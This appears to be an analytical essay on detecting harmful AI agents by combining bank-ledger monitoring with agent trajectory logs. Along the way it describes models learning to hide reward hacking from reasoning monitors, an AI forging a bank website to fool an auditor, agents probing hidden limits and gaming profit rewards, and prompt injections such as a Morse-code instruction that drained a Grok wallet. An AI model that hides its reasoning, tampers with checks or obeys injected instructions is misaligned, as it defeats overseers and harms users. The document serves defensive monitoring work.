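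In one of his cases, North Korean computer workers used other people's identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, with help from an American who made them appear to be based in the United States. Each company's payroll could be accurate and still not show a reader where the money was going. Invented business reasons can mislead a reader in a similar way. Buyers for Iran's weapons programmes routed goods through third countries under false descriptions, with matching invoices and customs papers, which a bank that finances trade sees even though it rarely sees the goods.

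Arnold's paper covers both things that have happened and things he expects, and they deserve different weight.

| Documented | Forecast |
|---|---|
| North Korean workers use AI to write job applications and invent online identities | AI creates and runs whole networks of shell companies |
| They use live deepfakes (AI-generated video of a person) in job interviews | AI changes the description of a cargo to suit each port's inspections |
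| Fraudsters used a deepfake video call to get nearly $27 million from the engineering firm Arup | AI agents run an entire evasion scheme with little human help |
| American banks have reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023 | AI probes banks' screening systems to find the level at which they raise an alert |

The paper's summary states that countries under sanctions "are beginning" to use AI to find weaknesses in screening systems, but the chapter on the subject describes only what such AI could do and gives no case of it. Arnold also quotes FATF's 2025 finding that the evidence on AI was too new to support conclusions. His research ended in November 2025, before the incidents of 2026 showed how much agents could do unsupervised.

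The most important forecast for ledger monitoring may be that AI will make fewer clerical errors. Shell companies need a lot of paperwork, and investigators often find a network because somebody filled in a form wrongly. Mistakes in one ship's registration led UN investigators to evasion networks they hadn't known about. If software fills in the forms correctly, investigators lose that evidence, even if every registry and bank is as honest as before.

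To go unnoticed, a false explanation still has to agree with other records. Arnold suggests that banks use AI to look for contradictions, such as a shipment described as textiles that weighs as much as heavy machinery. This works better when the records come from a source the customer doesn't control, such as a port's weighbridge. Trajectory monitors also need independent records, because a model's own explanation can mislead them, as when Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was simulated.

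### Behaviour that moves elsewhere

North Korea has changed its sources of income several times. It used to send workers abroad to work on building sites and in restaurants and clinics. In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered countries to send these workers home by the end of 2019, and soon after that deadline North Korea closed its borders because of the pandemic. It then had thousands of people work remotely for foreign technology companies, where, according to US government guidance, one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. After governments warned employers about them, the workers began using the AI tools described above.

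This is good evidence that a determined state can find another channel, though the pandemic makes it hard to say how much of the change was due to the ban. It doesn't show what an ordinary fraudster would do. Changing channels costs money and takes skill, so some fraudsters may give up. AI agents could make the change cheaper and easier, because an agent that can fill in one company's forms can probably learn to fill in another's.

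Someone who moves away from one ledger may appear in another. North Korea has used cryptocurrency since 2016, and Arnold notes that serious enforcement took several years to catch up. Iran followed in 2018. An Iranian maker of drone parts used the stablecoin Tether to avoid the scrutiny of ordinary payment firms, but Tether transactions are recorded on a ledger that anyone can read, and in September 2025 American prosecutors asked a court for the contents of the company's cryptocurrency wallet.

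Displacement can make a monitor look successful. Suppose 100 operators run harmful accounts at a bank, and its monitor catches 40 of them a year. Half the operators then move to a service with no monitor. The bank now catches 20 a year, and its managers may conclude that crime has halved, although all 100 operators are still at work. To detect the move, somebody would have to check a random sample of the activity that the monitor doesn't cover. AI companies have the same problem with agent traffic that escapes their monitoring.

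Another response is to monitor more channels at once. In Project Hertha, the BIS Innovation Hub's experiment with artificial payments, banks' models found 26% more unfamiliar crime when they were given the payment system's scores as well as their own data. Arnold misreads this as AI's gain over fixed rules, but the result supports wider coverage more than it supports AI over rules.

### Penalising what a model writes

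Training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, even if nobody intends it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Under such a penalty, a model can improve its score either by giving up reward hacking or by no longer mentioning it.

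The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements. The first two rows below are set to 100 at the start.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

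Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the shortcuts themselves seem to have become more common. The figures also allow a rough estimate of what a monitor would have reported. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it discussed about 89 and did not mention about 11. By the end it took 126, discussed 80 and did not mention about 46. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model discussed would have reported a 10% fall, although the total had risen by 26%. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have done much worse.

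In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other run. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and even with the penalty, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts were still readable in the reasoning at the end. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

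OpenAI researchers had found something similar in March 2025, when they deliberately penalised a coding model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model learned to hide its intention and still cheated often. The Google run suggests that a developer can get the same result by accident, and may not notice if they judge progress by what the model writes.

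Some models may also be able to control their reasoning without any such training. OpenAI has found it reassuring that models do this poorly, but *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does it very well and still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test that didn't exist when Google released the model. High control removes one reason to trust a model's written reasoning, though it doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

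### When every check agrees

If a developer checks an AI system's results instead of its reasoning, the system may be able to influence those checks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term measurement tampering for cases where a system manipulates several measurements so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. The paper provides four sets of test cases for methods of detecting such tampering.

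The simplest example involves a diamond in a vault, both represented as objects in a short computer program. Three tests check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. In one case, a robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code forces the tests for shine and name to give the expected answers. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because all three tests pass even though the diamond is gone, as opposed to a real positive, where the tests pass and the diamond is there.

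Another set, which is much closer to ledger monitoring, consists of stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor in each story checks the result by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories the AI earns the money, and in others it plans to deceive the auditor, in one case with a forged copy of the bank's website and invented transaction records. GPT-4 also decides what the auditor would find and whether the money is really in the account, so the set can be used to test detection methods but not to estimate how often a real agent would attempt such deception.

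The bank's own ledger is accurate in every version of the forged-website story. The auditor's mistake is to read a copy that the AI controls. Adding more checks helps only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of getting past any one check. If it must get past three independent checks, its chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if an auditor calls the bank using a phone number from the forged website, both checks depend on that website, and the AI's chance of getting past both may still be close to 10%. A bank that monitors its own ledger avoids this problem, but an operator who asks an agent to report the balance is fully exposed to it.

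Roger and colleagues' detection methods use trusted cases, where people understand the AI's actions well enough to rule out tampering, to try to detect tampering in cases nobody fully understands. The methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. One hope is that tampering will often fool only some of the checks, so that the website shows a profit that doesn't appear in the transactions. Comparing the checks could then reveal tampering that no single check would catch.

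### When the account balance is the reward

Direct access to the bank's ledger would expose the forged website, but not an AI that really has the money because it stole it. To make detection harder, Roger and colleagues included stories in which the AI makes its profit through hacking, identity theft or forgery. These stories count as real positives if the money is in the account, because the question is only whether the AI met its target.

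This matters for any agent whose training rewards profit or a growing balance. The ledger is then both the training target and the evidence used for monitoring, and training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the figure. An agent could add $10,000 to an account in several ways.

| What the agent does | What the bank records | What the balance leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a service at a profit | Payments from customers | Little |
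| Borrows $10,000 | A deposit from a lender | The debt |
| Stops paying suppliers | Fewer outgoing payments | The unpaid bills |
| Sells goods that never arrive | Payments from customers | The refunds still to come, and the harm to buyers |

Every entry in the ledger is true. Rewarding profit instead of the balance would stop the loan and the unpaid bills from raising the agent's reward, because accountants subtract what a business owes. The fraud would still look like good business until the buyers complained. If training scores the agent after a week and complaints take a month, the agent gets its full reward for the fraud.

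Penalising the agent whenever a monitor flags it can fail in the same way as Google's penalty on reasoning. Suppose an honest sale earns $30 and a fraudulent one $100. The monitor flags 20% of frauds, and each flag costs the agent $600. Fraud then earns an average of $100 − 0.2 × $600 = −$20, so honest selling is the better choice. But if the agent finds a kind of fraud that the monitor flags only 10% of the time, that fraud earns an average of $100 − 0.1 × $600 = $40. Training will favour it over honesty, and the monitor's flags will understate how common fraud is.

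Tomašev and colleagues argue against rewarding profit alone. They would base rewards partly on how an agent behaves, give lasting results more weight than quick gains, and charge agents for harming others. An agent would also deposit a bond before taking on a risky task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. These measures would capture some of what an agent's balance doesn't show. But they all rely on further judgements that agents can learn to exploit during training, and the paper acknowledges that AI judges would themselves need protection against manipulation.

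A developer can protect a monitor by using its flags to alert people and never as part of the reward. That protection weakens if the developer responds to each alert by changing the training until the alerts stop, because this selects a model that the monitor doesn't flag, even without penalising the agent for flags. A bank's monitor is somewhat safer, since an AI company normally doesn't know what the bank flags.

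### Triggers that agents can't see

If agents learn to stay just below a known limit, a market can change the limit and keep it secret. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for their markets of AI agents, where monitors would use "dynamic and hidden metrics, akin to financial audits". They would also withhold details of the monitoring systems from all participating agents.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example replaces its fixed rule with a secret limit that it draws at random each morning. The limit is equally likely to be any number from 4 to 12, and the bank blocks the payment that reaches it.

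| New recipients a day | Fixed limit of 10 | Secret limit from 4 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never blocked | Never blocked |
| 5 | Never blocked | Blocked on 22% of days |
| 9 | Never blocked | Blocked on 67% of days |

An agent that pays nine people a day now has only a 4% chance of getting through three days without a block. To be safe, it would have to pay three people a day, which cuts its takings from $450 to $150. Even if it works out the range of limits, it can't know that day's limit. A secret limit that never changed would be weaker, because an agent or an insider might discover it once and for all.

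This harms honest firms. A firm that pays five new suppliers a day had no trouble under the fixed rule, but now has a payment blocked about every fifth day. If the bank had 1,000 such firms for each harmful agent, it would block payments from about 222 of them a day. The owners don't know the rules, so they can't avoid this by following them. They would also struggle to show that the bank treated them unfairly, or that its secret triggers affect some groups more than others, such as people who send money abroad. *Distributional AGI Safety* does not discuss these harms. They would be smaller in a market built for agents, where everyone has agreed to the monitoring beforehand, than at a bank whose customers need an account to pay the rent.

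Arnold says banks already hesitate to use models whose decisions they can't explain to a regulator, and wants governments to give such models some legal protection. A secret limit is easier to defend than such a model because the bank can show the regulator exactly how the limit works. The regulator could then test whether the limit was fair without publishing it.

Arnold also proposes a circuit breaker for automated payments, such as one that freezes a chain of transfers passing through ten countries in ten seconds. If that rule were public and fixed, it would invite the threshold probing he predicts elsewhere in the paper. It might still be worth having, because it would force agents to slow down.

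How unfair a secret trigger is depends largely on what happens when an account sets it off. A bank could publish the limits at which it blocks payments, so that honest operators can design their agents to respect them. It could then use secret, changing triggers only to decide which accounts an analyst reviews. The firm with five new suppliers a day would keep paying them while the analyst read its file. A harmful agent could also keep paying until the analyst had finished, but no faster than the published limit allowed.

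## Using both records together

Checking an agent's ledger and trajectory together can catch misbehavior that one record alone would miss. An agent that has learned to stay below a bank's limits may still describe its plan in its reasoning, and the ledger may still show a payment that an agent's false explanations hide. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes.

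### When a second signal is worth having

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and so bases pay on the result. Holmstrom proved the informativeness principle, which is that a second signal, such as a supervisor's report, is worth using if and only if it gives information about the worker's effort that the result doesn't.

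In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. An early breakdown may mean that the repairman was careless, or that a part outside the repairman's control failed. The employer can judge the repairman's effort better by finding out which part failed, so the pay should depend on that.

In symbols, a signal y is worthless exactly when

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

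where f is the probability of getting the result x together with the signal y when the worker's effort is a. Effort then affects only h, which doesn't contain y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. If no such split exists, the signal has some value however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to get and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle can fail where a mathematical shortcut in the proof is invalid, and gives a more general condition under which a signal almost always has value.

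Holmstrom's statistical condition also applies to detection, although AI agents don't work for wages. A trajectory flag adds information if, among accounts that a ledger monitor has already flagged, the trajectory monitor flags harmful ones more often than harmless ones. This condition is easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't show how much the extra flag helps. The worker in Holmstrom's model chooses only how hard to work, while an AI agent may be able to write a misleading trajectory, which would make the trajectory flag less informative.

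### What a second flag does to precision

Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Among N accounts, bN are harmful and the monitor flags rbN of them. It also flags f(1 − b)N of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In a made-up example, a bank has 10 million accounts, 100 of which are harmful. Its ledger monitor catches 80% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A trajectory monitor catches 70% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The monitors' errors are independent if, within each group of accounts, a flag from one monitor doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other.

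| What the bank acts on | Harmful accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger flag alone | 80 | 99,999 | 0.08% |
| Trajectory flag alone | 70 | 50,000 | 0.14% |
| Both flags, independent errors | 56 | 500 | 10% |
| Both flags, with a tenth of the ledger monitor's false alarms also tripping the trajectory monitor | 56 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Either flag, independent errors | 94 | 149,500 | 0.06% |

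With the ledger monitor alone, analysts would open about 1,250 files for each harmful account they found. By comparison, large American banks file a report for about one alert in 25. If analysts opened only the files flagged in both records, they would open about ten for each harmful account they found, but they would miss 44 harmful accounts instead of 20. If the two records shared a tenth of their false alarms, analysts would have to open about 180 files per harmful account.

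A second flag adds much less evidence when the two monitors share false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by the monitor's recall divided by its false positive rate. The ledger flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.01, or 80, which raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. An independent trajectory flag multiplies them by another 0.7/0.005, or 140. If the trajectory monitor also flags a tenth of the ledger monitor's false alarms, its flag multiplies the odds by only 0.7/0.1, or 7, though it is still informative in Holmstrom's sense.

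Acting on either flag catches 94 of the 100 harmful accounts but produces nearly 1,600 flags for each one. That rule suits steps that take little effort and can be reversed, such as keeping a log for an extra month, while freezing an account calls for both flags. Overlap has a smaller effect on recall. Requiring both flags could catch anywhere from 50 to 70 of the harmful accounts, depending on how often the monitors miss the same ones.

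The table assumes that somebody can read every agent's trajectory. If 60 of the 100 harmful accounts belong to fraudsters who run their own models and keep the logs private, requiring both flags would catch only about 22 of them. The bank can't treat a missing trajectory as clean, but it also can't treat it as suspicious, since most of its customers may not use an agent.

Another difference is that a bank evaluates an account, while a trajectory monitor usually evaluates a single run. If the trajectory monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs and its errors are independent across runs, an honest account with 100 runs a month has a 39% chance of at least one false flag in a given month. The deployer would have to combine the evidence from all of an account's runs to keep the false positive rate per account at 0.5%.

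### Why monitors make the same mistakes

Unusual but lawful activity can look alarming in both records. For example, a fast-growing start-up may rent more servers every week, while its agent's log is full of commands that open accounts and copy programs. A security firm hired to test a client's defences may have an agent that buys odd services and writes about breaking into computers.

A bank and a deployer could measure this overlap with fairly little effort. Suppose the ledger monitor has flagged 1,000 honest customers who agree to let the deployer run its own monitor on their logs. The deployer's monitor would flag about five of them if the two monitors' errors were independent, and about 100 if a tenth of the false alarms overlapped.

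Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured shared errors in a related task, in which an agent proposes to pay an invoice and monitors decide whether to approve it. Each of the twelve monitors paired one of four small language models with one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. When an attacker forged a source or planted a false notice in it, the monitors that read that source often approved the fraud, and the others almost never did. Sharing a source was a good predictor of which monitors failed together, but sharing a model was not.

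Zanolini therefore counts sources instead of votes. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-based rule let through just as few frauds but blocked 7.4% of correct payments.

The monitors were easier to fool into blocking correct payments than into approving incorrect ones. All twelve read a written justification that the agent attached to each payment, and notes planted there, such as a false security warning, led many of the small models to block correct payments. One note fooled ten of the twelve on at least half of the payments. The other two both read the invoice, but a forged invoice could have fooled them into approving a fraud, so no rule could safely rely on them alone, and Zanolini's worst-case test failed. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment with the company's supplier record solved the problem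 for the attacks in the study, because notes cannot change the program's result. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the notes that had fooled the small models.

None of these monitors read the agent's reasoning, so the study didn't test combining the ledger with the trajectory. But the justification is a small piece of a trajectory, and it did so much damage because every monitor read it. If a bank's ledger monitor reads the agent's explanation of a payment, it loses some of the independence that makes a second record useful. Each monitor should reach its verdict from its own record before anyone combines the verdicts.

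Separate records can still have a common origin. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts independent sources by the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. The paper applies a rough version of this test to 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists and finds that about three quarters rest on a single issuing authority, even though some lists repeat one another's entries and so look like separate confirmation. Records of an agent's actions can have the same problem. A receipt in the trajectory contains data from the shop, and the agent itself may have written the payment reference in the bank's ledger, so a match between that reference and the agent's stated purpose confirms very little.

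Having several models read the same trajectory is a weaker check than combining the trajectory with the ledger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Answering exam questions is very different from monitoring agents, but both results suggest that a second model adds less than its separate accuracy implies.

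### Tests that combine reasoning and payments

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine real financial records with the full trajectories of real agents. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) comes closest. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, whose detectors they tested. They generated artificial sessions in which agents buy online services, with parameters set from real price and payment data. Each session contains the agent's stated reasoning as well as its payments. They then added 20 kinds of fraud or abuse and set the detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions.

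Reasoning could help with only four of the 20 kinds.

| What goes wrong | Caught from reasoning | Caught from payments | Caught from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a planted instruction | 35% | 5% | 38% |
| The agent plans to evade a limit | 72% | 0% | 72% |
| The agent's payment doesn't match its stated intention | 52% | 13% | 59% |
| Somebody has tampered with the description of a tool | 35% | 4% | 35% |

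Joining the records should help most with mismatches between intention and payment, because the payment contradicts a claim made in the reasoning. Yet adding the payment detectors caught only about three more of the 46 sessions. This is weak evidence of what a proper comparison could achieve, since the last column counts sessions that either set of detectors flagged. A monitor that read the stated intention and the payment side by side might do much better.

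Combining detectors also combines their false alarms. Srivastava and Paul note that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest sessions, would together flag 47%. They avoided this by setting one threshold for the combined score, and in the main test the system flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. At that setting, it detected eight of the 20 kinds of fraud no better than chance. In one of these, a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% more than the quoted price, which was hard to detect because honest prices in the data varied by as much.

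Other recent work covers parts of the problem. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) adds an agent's identity, trustworthiness and spending limits to payment data, but leaves out its trajectory. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) uses two monitors with different inputs to control the same workflow, but that workflow publishes reports and doesn't move money.

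### Three designs

A bank and a deployer can benefit from both sets of records without merging them. One can alert the other, or they can rely on a spending limit, which requires no detection.

| Design | Who shares what | Cost in privacy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ledger alert opens a trajectory | The bank sends the agent's ID and the payment details, and the deployer returns a verdict | The deployer examines the logs of many innocent users and learns whom the bank suspects | Harm that leaves no unusual entry, and agents whose operators keep the logs |
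| A trajectory alert freezes spending | The deployer sends the agent's ID and a request to stop | The deployer monitors every run, but the bank reads none of the logs | Agents that no deployer monitors, and harm that costs nothing |
| A spending limit | The operator or bank gives the limit to whoever processes the payment | Very little | Harm within the limit, and harm that needs no money |

### A ledger alert that opens a trajectory

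Holmstrom describes a "conditional information system", in which the employer pays for the second signal only when the result is bad. A bank could do the same by asking for a trajectory only when its own monitor flags an account. In the made-up example, the deployer would examine about 100,000 accounts instead of 10 million, and would confirm 556 of the flags if the errors were independent. The 20 harmful accounts that the ledger monitor missed would still go undetected.

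*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) demonstrates this sequence in a simulated security team of agents. A phishing email contains hidden instructions meant to add its sender to a list of approved addresses. A filter that needs little compute picks out the change to the list from the routine work. A language model then reads the history, traces the change to the email, blocks it and isolates the agent responsible. Both the filter and the language model use the agents' own records, so this is evidence for reading selectively but not for joining a ledger to a trajectory.

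To open the right trajectory, the deployer has to know which run made the payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes an "evidence envelope" that ties a payment to the user's mandate, the budget, the price quote and the delivery receipt, but the industry has no common format for one yet. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records without anything like this, but both wanted to find the answer.

The deployer can keep the log to itself and return only a verdict, so the bank doesn't see the user's emails and files. The bank then has to trust the deployer, which may not want to lose the customer. A regulator could check the deployer's verdicts by sending it alerts about test agents whose behaviour the regulator already knows.

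Reviews must also be worth their cost. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data is $0.007, so a $1 review costs 143 times as much. They conclude that when payments are very small, a person should review an agent only after enough evidence has built up against it. In their model, reviewing individual payments becomes affordable once the typical payment is above roughly $0.50.

### A trajectory alert that freezes spending

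The deployer can also alert the bank or wallet company. If the deployer's monitor flags a run, the deployer asks the bank or wallet company to stop the agent's payments. This works before anything suspicious appears in the ledger.

*ScamWorld* (2026), a test of how web agents deal with online fraud, suggests that trajectories can contain a useful warning before a payment. Agents that had raised a concern about a purchase still paid in 328 of 1,433 cases (23%). When card details, passwords or wallet access were involved, they continued in only 3 of 360 cases. Holding every payment the agent had raised a concern about would have stopped all 328. How many honest purchases this would delay depends on how often agents raise similar concerns about honest shops.

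False alarms do more harm in this design than in one where a flag only leads to a review. The trajectory monitor in the made-up example would freeze 50,000 harmless accounts. The bank can reduce the damage by freezing less than the whole account. Mastercard issues agents their own digital credentials, with permissions and limits that the cardholder sets. Blocking those credentials could stop the agent while leaving the customer's own card working.

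A freeze doesn't stop the run, so an agent that is copying a database can carry on. The deployer has to end the run as well. The advantage of asking the bank to act is that it also stops payments the agent has scheduled that haven't gone out yet.

### Limits that need no detection

AWS offers a spending limit in AgentCore payments, a service through which agents pay for online data and software. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, the operator sets a maximum amount and an expiry time for each payment session. Ordinary software checks every payment against the limit before signing it, so the agent can't get around the limit by arguing for an exception. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) adds that payments appear in the same logs as the rest of the agent's run, so an operator who uses the service already has the payment record joined to the record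 of the run.

Limits can cover recipients as well as amounts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker sent the wallet a token that gave the wallet extra permissions, then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message containing a payment instruction. Grok passed the instruction on to a bot that controlled the money, and the bot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A list of approved recipients could have blocked the payment without anyone understanding the trick. A cap on amounts could have caught the $450,000 that Lobstar Wilde sent by mistake.

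Suppose the 100 harmful accounts in the made-up example belong to hijacked agents, each of which would take $10,000 from its user over 30 days. If the bank requires both flags and stops 56 of them before they take anything, the other 44 take $440,000. A limit of $50 a day on each account, without a monitor, would hold the total to $150,000. Together, the limit and the monitor would reduce it to $66,000. The limit would also block honest purchases above $50 until the user approved them.

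Spending limits can also fail. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. The cases come from public reports by software developers, so they don't show how common overruns are. Some frameworks for building agents had no spending limit. In others, several agents shared a budget without coordinating. For example, two agents may both see that $10 is left and spend $8 each. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. A counter that made each agent wait its turn prevented every overrun.

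An operator may not notice that a limit doesn't work until an agent exceeds it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a method for capping agents' spending in advance, reports that its own software had failed to enforce a limit even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper recommends deleting the enforcement code to see whether any test fails. An operator who can't change the code could instead let a harmless agent try to overspend.

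The payment software also has to enforce the limit, because agents in *ScamWorld* sometimes treated a spending limit in their instructions as approval of unexpected fees. Even a limit that works controls only how much an agent spends, not what it does with a purchase such as a $40 server. *ActWithin* (2026) bounds the loss from wrong payments in a batch, and its guarantee likewise covers only the sums paid.

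A fraudster would set a high limit, so to restrain misuse, a bank or cloud company would have to impose its own low limit on new accounts and raise it as each account builds up a record. A patient fraudster could still wait for the increase, and an honest start-up that needs a hundred servers in its first week would have to ask for an exception.
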